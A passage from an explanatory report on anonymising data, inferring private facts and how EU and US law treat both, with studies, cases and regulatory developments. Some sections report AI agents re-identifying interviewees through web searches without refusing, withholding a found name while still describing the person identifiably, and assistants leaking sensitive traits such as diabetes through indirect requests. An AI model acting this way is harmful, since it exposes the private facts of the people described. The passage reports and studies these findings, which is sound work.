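The differentially private method guarantees privacy only for each word separately. The values of ε add up, so 1,000 words at ε = 10 total 10,000, which is too high to give a meaningful guarantee for the whole interview. Yet even ε = 10 per word made the text unusable. The noise tests on the Nagoya movement data had a similar result, in that the data were either useful or protected, but not both.

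These tests all measured re-identification. Shen, Xu and colleagues tested attribute inference in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) by having a language model guess eight traits from Reddit-style texts. The model was right 65% of the time on the original texts, 41% after masking and 37% after rewriting against a simulated attacker. Masking cut correct guesses about location from 59% to 10%, because place names are easy to find. It did not reduce correct guesses about income, which went from 74% to 76%.

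Shen and colleagues' own method keeps the details a writer needs to make a point and hides the rest. With this method, 35% of guesses about these texts were correct, and more of the original text was kept than with either alternative. The method also kept more of the text from SynthPAI's invented users, but 41% of guesses were correct, compared with 33% after ordinary rewriting.

### Why a German study found masking very safe

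Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, got a much better result with 400 German hospital discharge letters. They ran 13 programs that look for names and other identifiers, and replaced anything that at least one program flagged. This missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person. The lead author, Maier (2026), wrote in a newsletter post of the same title that with enough detectors, "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

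Using so many detectors replaces about 13% of the harmless words in these letters. A program that extracts medications from the letters became slightly worse, scoring 0.346 instead of 0.371. Requiring more agreement between detectors would spare more words but miss more names. In a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, requiring two detectors to agree raised the number of names left visible from 152 to 1,816.

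Maier and colleagues also attacked the protected texts. They first tried to match replacement names to real ones by how often each appeared, but this identified nobody. They then tried to recognise a person from the words around their name in other documents. On the Enron emails, this second method ranked the right person first for 72% of queries before the names were replaced and for 0.9% afterwards, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. On the hospital letters, the trained attack did no better than chance.

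The letters were a poor test of that attack, as Maier and colleagues point out. Even with the names left in, it succeeded for only 2.7% of queries, because more than half the patients appeared in a single letter and all discharge letters sound alike. The letters had already been de-identified, so some other identifying details may have been missing, and the researchers had inserted artificial names for the detectors to find. They also left all dates unchanged, and a relative or employer may well know when someone was in hospital.

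The main difference is that the German study tested whether software can find names, while Wen and Li tested whether an agent can identify people without them. None of the German attacks searched the web for someone who matched the patient's story. Wen and Li's interviewees all had public pages about their work, whereas few patients have public pages about their heart treatment. The two results are therefore compatible. Thirteen detectors can hide nearly every name in a letter, which is probably enough for a patient whose illness has left no public trace but is much weaker protection for a politician whose operation was in the news.

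The German tests also provide some evidence that false details protect better than blanks. A language model had to pick the name of a person in a published court judgment from ten candidates. It chose correctly 34% of the time when a neutral label had replaced the name in the judgment, but only 11% of the time when a false name had replaced it. The model had probably seen the judgments in training, and the false name misled it. An attacker who knows about the substitution can replace the false names with blanks.

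### Synthetic data

A publisher can also train a model on the real records and release artificial ones that follow the same patterns. No artificial record belongs to a real person, which makes re-identification harder, but a model that has memorised an unusual patient's record may produce a near copy of it. Attackers can sometimes also tell whose data the model was trained on. Training the model with differential privacy limits both problems but, as usual, reduces accuracy.

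Attributes can still be inferred from general patterns, because the publisher wants to preserve those patterns. Less obvious patterns may disappear. For example, the artificial copy of the bank records lost most of the link between card balance and credit limit, which protected the customers but would have misled an analyst who needed that link.

### Controlling who gets the data

All these methods change the data. A data holder can instead leave the data more detailed and restrict who uses them and how. For one recipient,

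risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds.

If an attack on a dataset would succeed half the time, and there is a 20% chance that a recipient tries one, the risk of a successful attack is 10%. If contracts, penalties and audits cut the chance of an attempt to 1%, the risk falls to 0.5% without blurring the data. The limits on how Google's rivals may use the searches shared with them are based on the same reasoning.

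This covers all three kinds of disclosure at once, since it makes any attack less likely. But the data stay as revealing as before, so everything depends on the first number, which is usually a guess. The number also grows with the number of recipients. With 100 recipients who each carry an independent risk of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

A contract also does not prevent leaks. The researchers who accidentally posted UK Biobank records online had all got the records through a controlled system. Keeping the data on the holder's own computers is safer because users can run analyses there without taking copies away, and auditors can check what they ran.

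In the smart-meter study, for example, the energy company EDF UK provided the readings in a secure environment, under a contract that the university's data protection officer had reviewed, and approved the publication of the results. The study's results suggest that weekly codes alone would have left the data badly exposed. The drawback is that outsiders can't get the readings to check the findings. Wen and Li have also withheld their interviews because the interviews describe real people, but they plan a service that lets other researchers run tests without seeing them.

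The holder can also end controlled access, whereas nobody can recall a published file. This matters because, as Li and colleagues warn, text that resists inference by today's models may not resist later ones.

### When a model withholds the name

AI companies can also train or instruct their models not to identify people. They can't count on the models to refuse on their own. Li and colleagues asked three models to identify interviewees 2,862 times in all, and no model refused.

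When Wen and Li explicitly instructed their 12 setups to protect privacy, the average share of interviews identified fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. Some models followed the instruction completely, others hardly changed, and Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people than without it.

An agent can find a person's name and still leave it out of its answer. In 37% of the responses that omitted the name, the agent had found it. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody under the instruction, yet the person's name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. More than half of the responses without a name still described the person in detail. One gave a research field, two institutions and an unusual job title, which anyone could type into a search engine. The name may also remain in the agent's search logs, where a company or an intruder could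 read it.

Users can try to make a language model refuse to guess their traits themselves. Yan and colleagues add a short string of words, chosen by trial and error, to the end of a post to trigger a refusal. Combined with rewriting the post, this cut the share of correct guesses by open models from about 50% to below 5%. The added words don't remove the clues, so an attacker who notices the string can delete it and ask again.

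Refusals therefore work best against accidental identification, when the user never wanted a name. They offer little protection against a determined attacker, who can write the instructions and run an open-weight model that no company supervises.

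## How far do consent and data minimisation limit inference?

Masking, noise and access controls protect data that somebody already holds. Consent and data minimisation apply earlier, when data is collected. Consent lets people decide what to hand over, and minimisation limits organisations to collecting what they need. Critics argue that neither covers inferred facts, because nobody collected them.

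### Agreeing to one fact and revealing another

The argument against consent is that data a person agrees to share can be used to infer things she did not agree to disclose. Suppose a customer lets a shop record her purchases, and a few other customers tell the shop that they are pregnant. The shop works out which purchases go with pregnancy and applies the pattern to everyone, which gives it an estimate of whether the first customer is pregnant. It never asked her whether she was, and she could not have foreseen the estimate, because nobody had found the pattern when she agreed.

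Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe how analysts at the American retailer Target learned the signs of pregnancy from the few customers who used its baby shower registry. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a small group that discloses a fact determines what a company can find out about everyone else. The company can infer that fact about people with no connection to the group, as long as they share some visible habit with it.

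A small group is enough because the accuracy of the pattern depends on how many people disclose, and hardly at all on how many don't, so one more woman keeping her pregnancy private makes no difference to it. If 30% of 1,000 registered women bought a certain product, the true figure for women like them is probably within three percentage points of that, whether the shop has 100,000 customers or 100 million.

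The weak point in inferring pregnancy from purchases is the assumption that other pregnant women shop like those who disclosed their pregnancies. Women who join a baby registry have usually told people about the pregnancy, and a woman who is hiding hers may shop differently. Barocas and Nissenbaum accept that withholding consent loses its value only as the people who disclose come closer to a representative sample. The shop also gets only a probability, and when a trait is rare, most of the customers it flags can lack that trait. A woman who pays cash and joins no loyalty scheme leaves the shop no record of her purchases to apply the pattern to. Withholding her purchases therefore still protects her much more than withholding only the fact that she is pregnant.

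Better privacy notices would not solve this. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, while a complete one would confuse even experts. A notice also can't describe a use the company hasn't thought of yet.

The legal scholar Viljoen argues that giving individuals more control misses the point of collecting data in a digital economy, which is to relate people to populations. Those relations produce much of the social value of data and much of the harm. A rule against inferring anything about a person without their consent would have stopped doctors from applying the smoking study to smokers who never took part.

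### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

Economists describe the same problem as an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on others. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, start with a platform that wants to buy data from two users. Knowing everything about either user is worth 1 to the platform. If the users' data correlate at ρ, buying one user's data also reveals a share ρ² of what there is to know about the other. If the second user then sells as well, she gives away only the remainder, so the lowest price she will accept is

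v × (1 − ρ²),

where v is the value she puts on her privacy. With a correlation close to 1, the price is close to zero, however much she cares.

Suppose the correlation between Ben's and Carla's data is 0.9, Ben values his privacy at 0.5 and Carla values hers at 3. If their data were unrelated, Ben would sell and Carla would refuse, because the platform would never pay her more than 1. But with this correlation, each person's data reveals 81% of what the other's would, so the platform can buy both cheaply.

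| | Ben | Carla | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy lost or information gained | −0.5 | −3 | +2 |
| Payment | +0.095 | +0.57 | −0.665 |
| Result | −0.405 | −2.43 | +1.335 |

Together they are 1.5 worse off than if nobody had sold anything. Carla can't avoid a loss by refusing to sell, because Ben's data alone would cost her 2.43 (81% of 3) and she would get no payment.

Many economists take people's willingness to give away data for little or nothing as a sign that they don't value privacy much. In this model the price is low because other people's data have already revealed most of what there was to protect. The market does harm only when data from people who don't mind sharing reveals information about people who do mind. If Carla valued her privacy at less than 1, the sale would be efficient, though the platform would keep most of the gain. Competition between platforms doesn't fix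 the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest an intermediary that alters each person's data so that it no longer carries information about anybody else.

The model shows how prices can collapse, but not how far they have fallen for any real kind of data. Two people's traits rarely correlate at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.5, Carla's price would fall by only a quarter, although the data of many similar users would lower it further.

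### Dropping the sensitive field

Minimisation is open to a similar objection, because deleting a sensitive column doesn't delete what the other columns reveal about it. In the bank records that Francis and Wagner used, for instance, other columns revealed the card balance. Most columns are less closely linked, but because such links exist, the survey *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) calls the number of fields a naive measure of privacy risk.

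Sometimes the purpose requires the revealing fields. A taxi firm that takes a patient to dialysis three times a week needs the address and the times, and a caterer has to know who ordered the kosher meal. Data minimisation permits both uses because it requires only that the data be necessary for the purpose. In other cases there is hardly any data to remove. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) cites the idea of a shopping trolley that suggests products based on its contents and how fast the customer is pushing it. The trolley can tailor its suggestions without identifying the customer.

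### What an assistant's messages give away

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI assistants that write messages for their users. They invented ten users, each with 27 ordinary facts in the assistant's memory, and added three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or a low income. The assistant then answered a routine request, for example about a conference hotel or a company dinner. A second language model read only the reply and guessed the user's private attributes.

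One assistant, booking a hotel for a user with diabetes, asked for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It never mentioned diabetes, but the travel coordinator could easily infer it from these requests.

The researchers generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if the guesser named the attribute from any of them. From the leak rate, they subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the same attribute when the assistant had never seen the sensitive records. They counted only cases where the task could be done without the sensitive information. In half the tests, they asked for data minimisation by telling the assistant not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

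| Model | Attribute named, no instruction | Attribute inferred, no instruction | Attribute named, with instruction | Attribute inferred, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

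The "inferred" columns use only the guesser's first guess. With the instruction, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but the guesser could still infer it in 13–21% of cases. The assistants did their tasks about as well with the instruction as without it. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer made little difference to what the guesser could infer.

Another test with GPT-6.1 Sol most closely resembles dropping a sensitive field. Most of the records named the person's condition, so the researchers removed the condition's name but kept the other details, such as the insulin and glucose monitors listed in a tax record. With the privacy instruction in place, the leak rate was 20.6% without the condition's name and 21.0% with it. The rate was lower, at 14.0%, when the memory contained only a statement such as "The person has type 1 diabetes".

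These rates overstate the risk from a single message. A case counted as a leak if at least one of its five replies gave the attribute away, so the rate per reply for GPT-6.1 Sol could be anywhere between about 4% and 21%. The guesser had also been told to look for private attributes, and its wrong guesses weren't penalised, so the test doesn't measure precision (the share of guesses that are correct). A real travel coordinator might not think about the attribute, or might guess wrongly.

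The test also suggests that data minimisation should work if it keeps the diabetes records from the assistant, which can't leak what it never sees. Huang and colleagues propose filtering out every record that a task doesn't need, but they have not tested such a filter. It would have to classify a receipt for glucose monitors as a health record. It would also make the assistant less useful, because without the diabetes records it would have no reason to ask for a fridge. Alternatively, the assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without giving a reason, and check with the user before sending anything more revealing.

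### Minimising a dataset for machine learning

In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) treated minimising training data as the mathematical problem of keeping as few entries of a table as possible without losing more than a set amount of model accuracy. A program could keep one customer's age and another's job, if those were the entries that helped.

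Much of the data was unnecessary. With records of a bank's telephone marketing campaign, the best program could discard 81% of the entries with a 2% drop in accuracy, or 94% with a 5% drop.

Privacy did not improve to match. The researchers gave an attacker the complete original records and had the attacker rank the minimised records by how well they fitted each one. The risk score was the average of

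1 / (place of the right record in the ranking),

which is 1 if the right record always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For a set of handwritten digits, the score stayed close to 1 for most methods even after they had removed about 80% of the data. The attacker had only about 450 images to choose from, and picking one out of 450 takes about 9 bits, which a few remaining pixels can supply. The bank data showed the same problem less strongly.

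How the data are minimised matters more than how much is left. Removing the columns least useful for prediction did little to prevent re-identification, because the remaining columns could still single people out. When whole records were deleted at random, the risk fell in step with the size of the dataset, because deleted records cannot be re-identified, but this does not protect the people whose records remain. Minimisation may also leave members of minorities more exposed, because minimisation programs tend to discard records that resemble many others and keep the unusual ones.

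The researchers also tried to fill in the deleted entries from patterns in other people's data. This worked less well as they deleted more, but a significant risk remained even in the smallest datasets.

The attacker in the re-identification test knew every original value, as in the Netflix simulations, and images of digits are a poor stand-in for personal records. The results therefore can't show how often a real attacker would succeed. They do show that shrinking a dataset doesn't reduce the risk by the same proportion. Ganesh and colleagues then changed the programs to favour deleting columns with many distinct values, which make individuals easiest to identify. For the digits, this cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. Minimisation can therefore protect people much better when it is designed to reduce re-identification risk rather than just the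 amount of data.

A regulator would still have to decide which data are necessary. When the researchers ran one program five times on the bank data, keeping a quarter of the entries each time, no two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than about 26%. Many different quarters of the data were sufficient, so hardly any particular entry was indispensable. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues also point out that if collecting much more data makes a model slightly more accurate, it is unclear from the law's word "necessary" whether the company may collect it.

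### How users judge inferences about themselves

The 18 ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues often didn't object to inferences they hadn't agreed to, although much of this argument assumes that people do. The users rated their comfort with the inferences a research tool had drawn from their chats at 4 out of 5 on average.

Surprise made a large difference to users' comfort. Comfort averaged 4.8 out of 5 for inferences that users found neither intrusive nor surprising, 3.2 for intrusive inferences they had expected, and 1.7 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. Fifteen of the 18 were troubled by how the system could have known. This supports the argument about foresight, since these people had typed every word themselves and still had not expected the conclusion.

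The tool's mistakes often came from treating details of a user's task as facts about the user. One user had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool took a detail in it to be true of the user. Another had brainstormed for a course on acting for business, and the tool inferred an interest in acting. Even among the 166 inferences that users considered accurate, they thought 23 were not useful for the system to know.

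Comfort depended most on who received the inference. It averaged 3.8 if the AI company used the inference to improve later conversations, 2.6 if advertisers used it, and 2.3 if other companies' tools used it to act for the user. Inferences about interests were the most welcome, and inferences about relationships were the least welcome.

The users wanted to correct or delete wrong inferences, keep some accurate ones from being shared further, and have others expire once a task was finished. Some wanted the company to ask before sharing anything. Because these decisions all concern inferences that already exist, Monteiro and colleagues conclude that limiting what people type can't be enough. People are also bad at predicting what a model could infer from their words. But asking permission every time could become a burden few people would tolerate.

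The participants were few, mostly young and familiar with AI, and all lived in the United States. They picked half the inferences themselves, and the other half were those the tool rated most sensitive. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how the public would react, but the gap between the AI company and everyone else is large enough to take seriously.

### What less data and consent still achieve

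Minimisation still helps. Few Americans remain unique when the day of birth is left out, and Reddit users whose accounts had only one film in common were much harder to match. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues find that the risk is generally lower when an organisation collects fewer facts per person.

Shorter histories help for the same reason, and deletion protects people from methods that don't exist yet. If AOL had kept and published only a few days of searches, AI agents would have had far less data to analyse twenty years later.

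Collecting less data also leaves less for an intruder to steal. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues list several points where an intruder could take data from a machine learning system, starting when a person submits it and ending where the company stores it. Facts that never leave the person's phone are safe at all of these points. Some systems limit the data they collect for a prediction by asking no further questions once the model's confidence in its answer is high enough. However, data minimisation can conflict with other protections, since a model trained with differential privacy needs more people's data to reach the same accuracy.

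Consent can still govern what happens to data and inferences. The users in Monteiro's study accepted the AI company's inferences partly because they had chosen to deal with it, but objected to advertisers, with whom they had no such agreement. Requiring a company to get separate permission before sharing an inference could respect that difference. Refusing consent can also keep an inference uncertain. A shop that estimates a 15% chance that a customer is pregnant knows much less than one with access to the customer's medical file.

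Barocas and Nissenbaum themselves think consent has a role, and compare it to consent in medicine. Before researchers ask a patient to join a study, an ethics board has decided that the risks are reasonable, so the patient's consent is the last of several checks, whereas consent is often the only check on the use of commercial data.

Some inferences benefit the person they are about. The traveller with diabetes may be glad to have the fridge, and one participant in Monteiro's study compared the inferences to a journal that revealed patterns in their life. Users were generally more comfortable with inferences they found useful. A ban on every inference that people had not asked for would also prevent these.

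### Judging the inference instead of the data

Three proposals would focus less on what data organisations collect and more on what they do with it. We can compare them using the example of the shop that predicts pregnancy.

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a right to reasonable inferences. It would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before using such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. The shop would have to justify inferring pregnancy from shopping baskets and show how often it was right.

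The weakness of a right to reasonable inferences is that there are few standards for what counts as reasonable. A flag that is right one time in seven may be accurate enough for sending vouchers but not for setting insurance premiums, and somebody has to decide how accurate each use must be. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that a challenge succeeds only if a decision breaks some standard.

In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows as people expect in a given setting. Those expectations depend on the kind of information, whom it is about, who receives it and on what terms. A customer may expect a shop to remember her purchases, but not to send her family a hint that she is pregnant. The theory fits what ChatGPT users said about advertisers better than any list of sensitive topics would.

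But someone has to say what the norms are, and new kinds of inference may not have any yet. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they turned the theory into AgentCIScope, a test of whether AI agents disclose information they should withhold. A language model played three people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and the researchers kept an item only if all three considered its disclosure inappropriate. They then had a model check each case against the text of a privacy policy. This method produces clear cases but discards the disputed ones, where people most need guidance.

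Even on the clear cases, the 12 agents leaked protected information in 32.5–94.4% of tasks. The researchers worded the tasks to elicit leaks, so rates in everyday use may be lower. The agents leaked personal preferences in 84.7% of cases and credit card details in 17.1%. They were much better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any context than information that was sensitive only in the context of the task.

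Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that the law should stop treating some kinds of data as sensitive in themselves. Many privacy laws give extra protection to categories such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Since ordinary data can reveal all of these, Solove argues, applying the laws consistently would extend that protection to nearly all personal data. He proposes making protection proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or passing on the data. A shop could then record purchases freely for stocktaking, but would face strict rules if it used them to predict pregnancies.

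This approach requires someone to predict the harm, but the shop can't tell which women would be in danger if their families saw the maternity vouchers it sends them.

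## How does the law treat anonymised data and inferred facts?

A regulator or court usually has to decide whether data are personal before weighing any harm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person. If nobody can identify the people in a dataset, the GDPR doesn't apply, so the holder needs no legal ground for using the data, can keep them forever and doesn't have to answer requests to see or delete them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, notes that California's privacy law also exempts such data, and that a dataset therefore becomes much cheaper to store, share and sell once it stops counting as personal. This gives companies a strong reason to call their data anonymous, even when the protection is weak.

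### A list of fields or a test of means

Under the Safe Harbor rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can de-identify data by removing 18 listed kinds of information. The rule settles details that the hospital would otherwise have to judge. The hospital may keep only the year of a date, must put everyone aged 90 or over into one group, and may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 residents.

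The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Rijo gives the example of a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare disease, which would fail this condition even after removing all 18 kinds of information. But according to the US health department's guidance, knowing about re-identification research doesn't by itself give a hospital actual knowledge about its own data. Instead of following the checklist, a hospital can have a statistical expert document that the risk of identification is very small, which keeps more useful detail but costs more.

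Under the GDPR, data are anonymous if nobody could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", considering cost, time and technology. This test comes from Recital 26, a passage that explains how to read the regulation. The GDPR has no list of identifiers whose removal makes data anonymous.

Cheap AI agents affect the two approaches differently. A doctor's note de-identified under Safe Harbor can still mention the patient's profession, number of children and favourite sport, because each is too common to identify anyone on its own. An agent might find the only person who fits all three, but the note would still comply, because the list of identifiers that must be removed hasn't changed.

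The same note could stop counting as anonymous under Recital 26. Suppose a publisher released 1,000 such notes when an investigator needed ten hours to trace each patient. A court might well have considered 10,000 hours of work disproportionate. If an agent can attempt each search for $4, as in the Hacker News test, attempting all 1,000 costs $4,000. The EDPB expects agents to make it cheaper to run known attacks and collect scattered information. It also says that anonymous data become personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and recommends that holders reassess that likelihood periodically.

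The European test therefore keeps up with the threat, but nobody can be sure of passing it for long.

### The same data in two pairs of hands

In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another who lacks the means to identify the people it describes.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the commenters that it would. Several of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions. The EDPS found that the SRB should have informed them.

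The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in September 2025 that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, according to its press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025). If the codes effectively stop a recipient from identifying people, the data can be anonymous for the recipient while remaining personal for the sender.

The SRB still had to mention Deloitte to the people who commented, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. Its duty to inform them applied when it collected their comments, and it could identify them at that point. The Court sent the case back to the EU's General Court, which had ruled for the SRB in 2023.

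The EDPB sets some limits on this ruling. An agency that analyses a shop's customer records on the shop's behalf has to treat them as personal if the shop can identify the customers, even if the agency can't. By contrast, when a hospital sends patient records to an independent research institute, the test is whether the institute has the means to identify the patients. But if the institute is reasonably likely to pass the records to someone who may be able to identify the patients, the records become personal for the institute too.

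The EDPB generally assumes that people will obey a legal ban on identifying anyone, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. But it treats a recipient's contractual promise not to identify anyone only as a supplement to technical protection, because the parties can change or ignore the contract.

### Three criteria in a draft

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on how to test for anonymity, *Guidelines 02/2026*, which would update an opinion from 2014. The text may still change, as the public consultation ends on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Data count as anonymous if they meet all three of the draft's criteria. These are demanding, as the invented psychiatric clinic's ten-patient table shows.

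The criterion of no record isolation requires that no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. It covers every column, whereas k-anonymity covers only the columns that the publisher expects an attacker to know. After the clinic blurs its table to make it 3-anonymous, the three women in their twenties each still have a different diagnosis, so each of their rows is unique. The row of the woman with bipolar disorder is also unique, so four of the ten rows fail the criterion.

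No linkage means nobody can connect a record to information about the same person in another dataset. An opinion survey without demographic questions would probably pass this test, because the answers exist nowhere else. The clinic's original table fails because anyone with a list of patients' ages, areas and sexes can connect Mr Hale to his record.

The no-inference criterion requires that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and couldn't have been drawn from general knowledge or from data about the population as a whole.

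Location tracks clearly fail as anonymised data because they show where a person lives and works. Aggregate results can fail too. If a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody scored the company culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member of the team is critical of it.

The EDPB suggests checking whether a conclusion relies on someone's own record by producing the release twice, with and without that record, much as Francis and Wagner do for their baselines. This test is closer to Dwork's view of privacy than to Dalenius's.

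In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain traits often fail to repay, and uses this to predict whether a new applicant will repay. The records can still be anonymous, because they contain nothing about the applicant. But the prediction is personal data because it concerns an identified person, so the GDPR applies to it even though the bank learned the pattern from anonymous records.

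Mr Brandt's case is harder, and the draft leaves cases like it open. Without his record, the clinic's table would still show two men of his age and area, both dependent on alcohol, so someone could still draw the same conclusion about him. But the EDPB describes the population at large as a large group, and two men are hardly that. In another example, the EDPB treats a diagnosis that someone could read off a grouped table as an inference from that table.

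Failing a criterion doesn't automatically make data personal, but the holder then has to examine whether anyone who might get the data could realistically identify a person. For the data to count as anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for everyone in the dataset. If one person remains exposed, the whole dataset counts as personal unless the holder handles the records separately. An average success rate, such as the one from the test on Google searches, isn't enough to show that the likelihood is insignificant for everyone.

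### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital rules. Under it, information would not be personal for a company that couldn't identify the person with the means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the Commission presented this as reflecting the Court's rulings. The first part resembles *EDPS v SRB*, but the part about later recipients contradicts the EDPB's reading of that judgment. Under the Commission's proposal, a data broker could argue that location records without names were not personal data in its hands, even while selling them to buyers who could work out the names.

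In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS objected to the change. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). By February 2026 the member states were preparing to drop the change. The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 countries including Ireland, Spain and Poland, protested that dropping it would undermine one of the package's main simplifications.

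The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had settled their position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they want to keep the present definition and add wording on coded data and on when someone is identifiable. An earlier Council working paper suggested moving part of Recital 26 into the binding text and asking the EDPB when coding effectively prevents others from identifying people.

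Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading its work on the package, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). On 17 November, an article listed on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned. The old definition therefore remains in force in December 2026, and the Commission's version has little chance without the member states' support.

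### When a deduction is sensitive data

The GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice considered whether this prohibition covers data from which a reader has to deduce such facts.

A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can usually tell from the name whether the partner is a man or a woman, and so infer the official's sexual orientation, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data, because a narrower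 reading of data protection law would weaken the protection it is meant to give.

Many inferences from shopping are less reliable than a deduction from a partner's name, which is usually right. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court ruled that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and could be for someone else. Data can therefore count as health data even when the inference about a person's health is only probable.

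The Court has not said how probable an inference must be for the underlying data to count as sensitive. A pharmacy order is strong evidence of a health problem, whereas unscented lotion is weak evidence of pregnancy, and the rulings leave a wide range between them unsettled. Solove objects to this breadth because nearly any record reveals something sensitive with some probability. The EDPB also notes that if a holder can't separate the sensitive data in a dataset from the rest, the whole dataset gets the stricter treatment.

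California's privacy law deals with inferences more directly. It counts them as personal information if a company draws them from other personal information to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask to see their data must also get these inferences, including those the company itself drew from public records, even though the law exempts the records.

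A customer in California could therefore learn that a shop has marked her as probably pregnant. The shop wouldn't have to reveal its formula if it is a trade secret, so she might not find out how often such predictions are right. Being able to see the inference also doesn't mean she can overturn it, though the proposed right to reasonable inferences would help with that. The rule doesn't cover inferences that a company uses only for something other than a profile, such as completing a delivery address.

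### The fine on IQVIA

In September 2026, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, applied the European test to a health database. It fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million for treating the records of a million patients as anonymous. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) describes the decision.

The records came from 800 family doctors and went back to 2001. An add-on in the doctors' software extracted them, and the doctors got the software free in return. IQVIA used the data for studies, some commissioned by drug companies.

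Each patient had a code that never changed, so years of diagnoses, prescriptions and tests accumulated under it, next to the patient's birth year, sex and location. IQVIA argued that the code was a meaningless string and that an assessment based on k-anonymity had found a low risk of re-identification. The Garante replied that scrambling an identifier doesn't make the record less unique, and that k-anonymity considers only some of the attributes. It also held that being able to re-identify people is enough to make the data personal, whether or not the company intends to.

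IQVIA also relied on *EDPS v SRB*, presenting itself as merely a partner in a project led by the doctors' professional society. But it had chosen the add-on, paid the software company, owned the database and ordered two risk assessments from a firm in its own group. The Garante concluded that IQVIA controlled the data from the moment of collection and couldn't claim to be an outside recipient.

The simplest failure was that the add-on didn't remove identifying details that doctors had typed into free-text fields. The database contained direct identifiers for 3,370 patients and health information on 3,080 of them. These patients were only about 0.3% of the million, but an attacker could have identified them just by reading the records.

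Because the GDPR applied, IQVIA had also broken several other rules. It had no adequate legal ground for using the data, had not properly informed patients and had set no limit on how long it would keep the records. The authority gave it 120 days to comply if it wants to continue. The company has reserved the right to appeal.

Hennis reports that the Garante uses the three criteria from 2014 (singling out, linkability and inference) and treats data as personal if they fail any of them. The EDPB's draft would be more lenient, because failing a criterion would only lead to further analysis. The draft might not have helped IQVIA, because the free text contained names.

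### US action against location brokers

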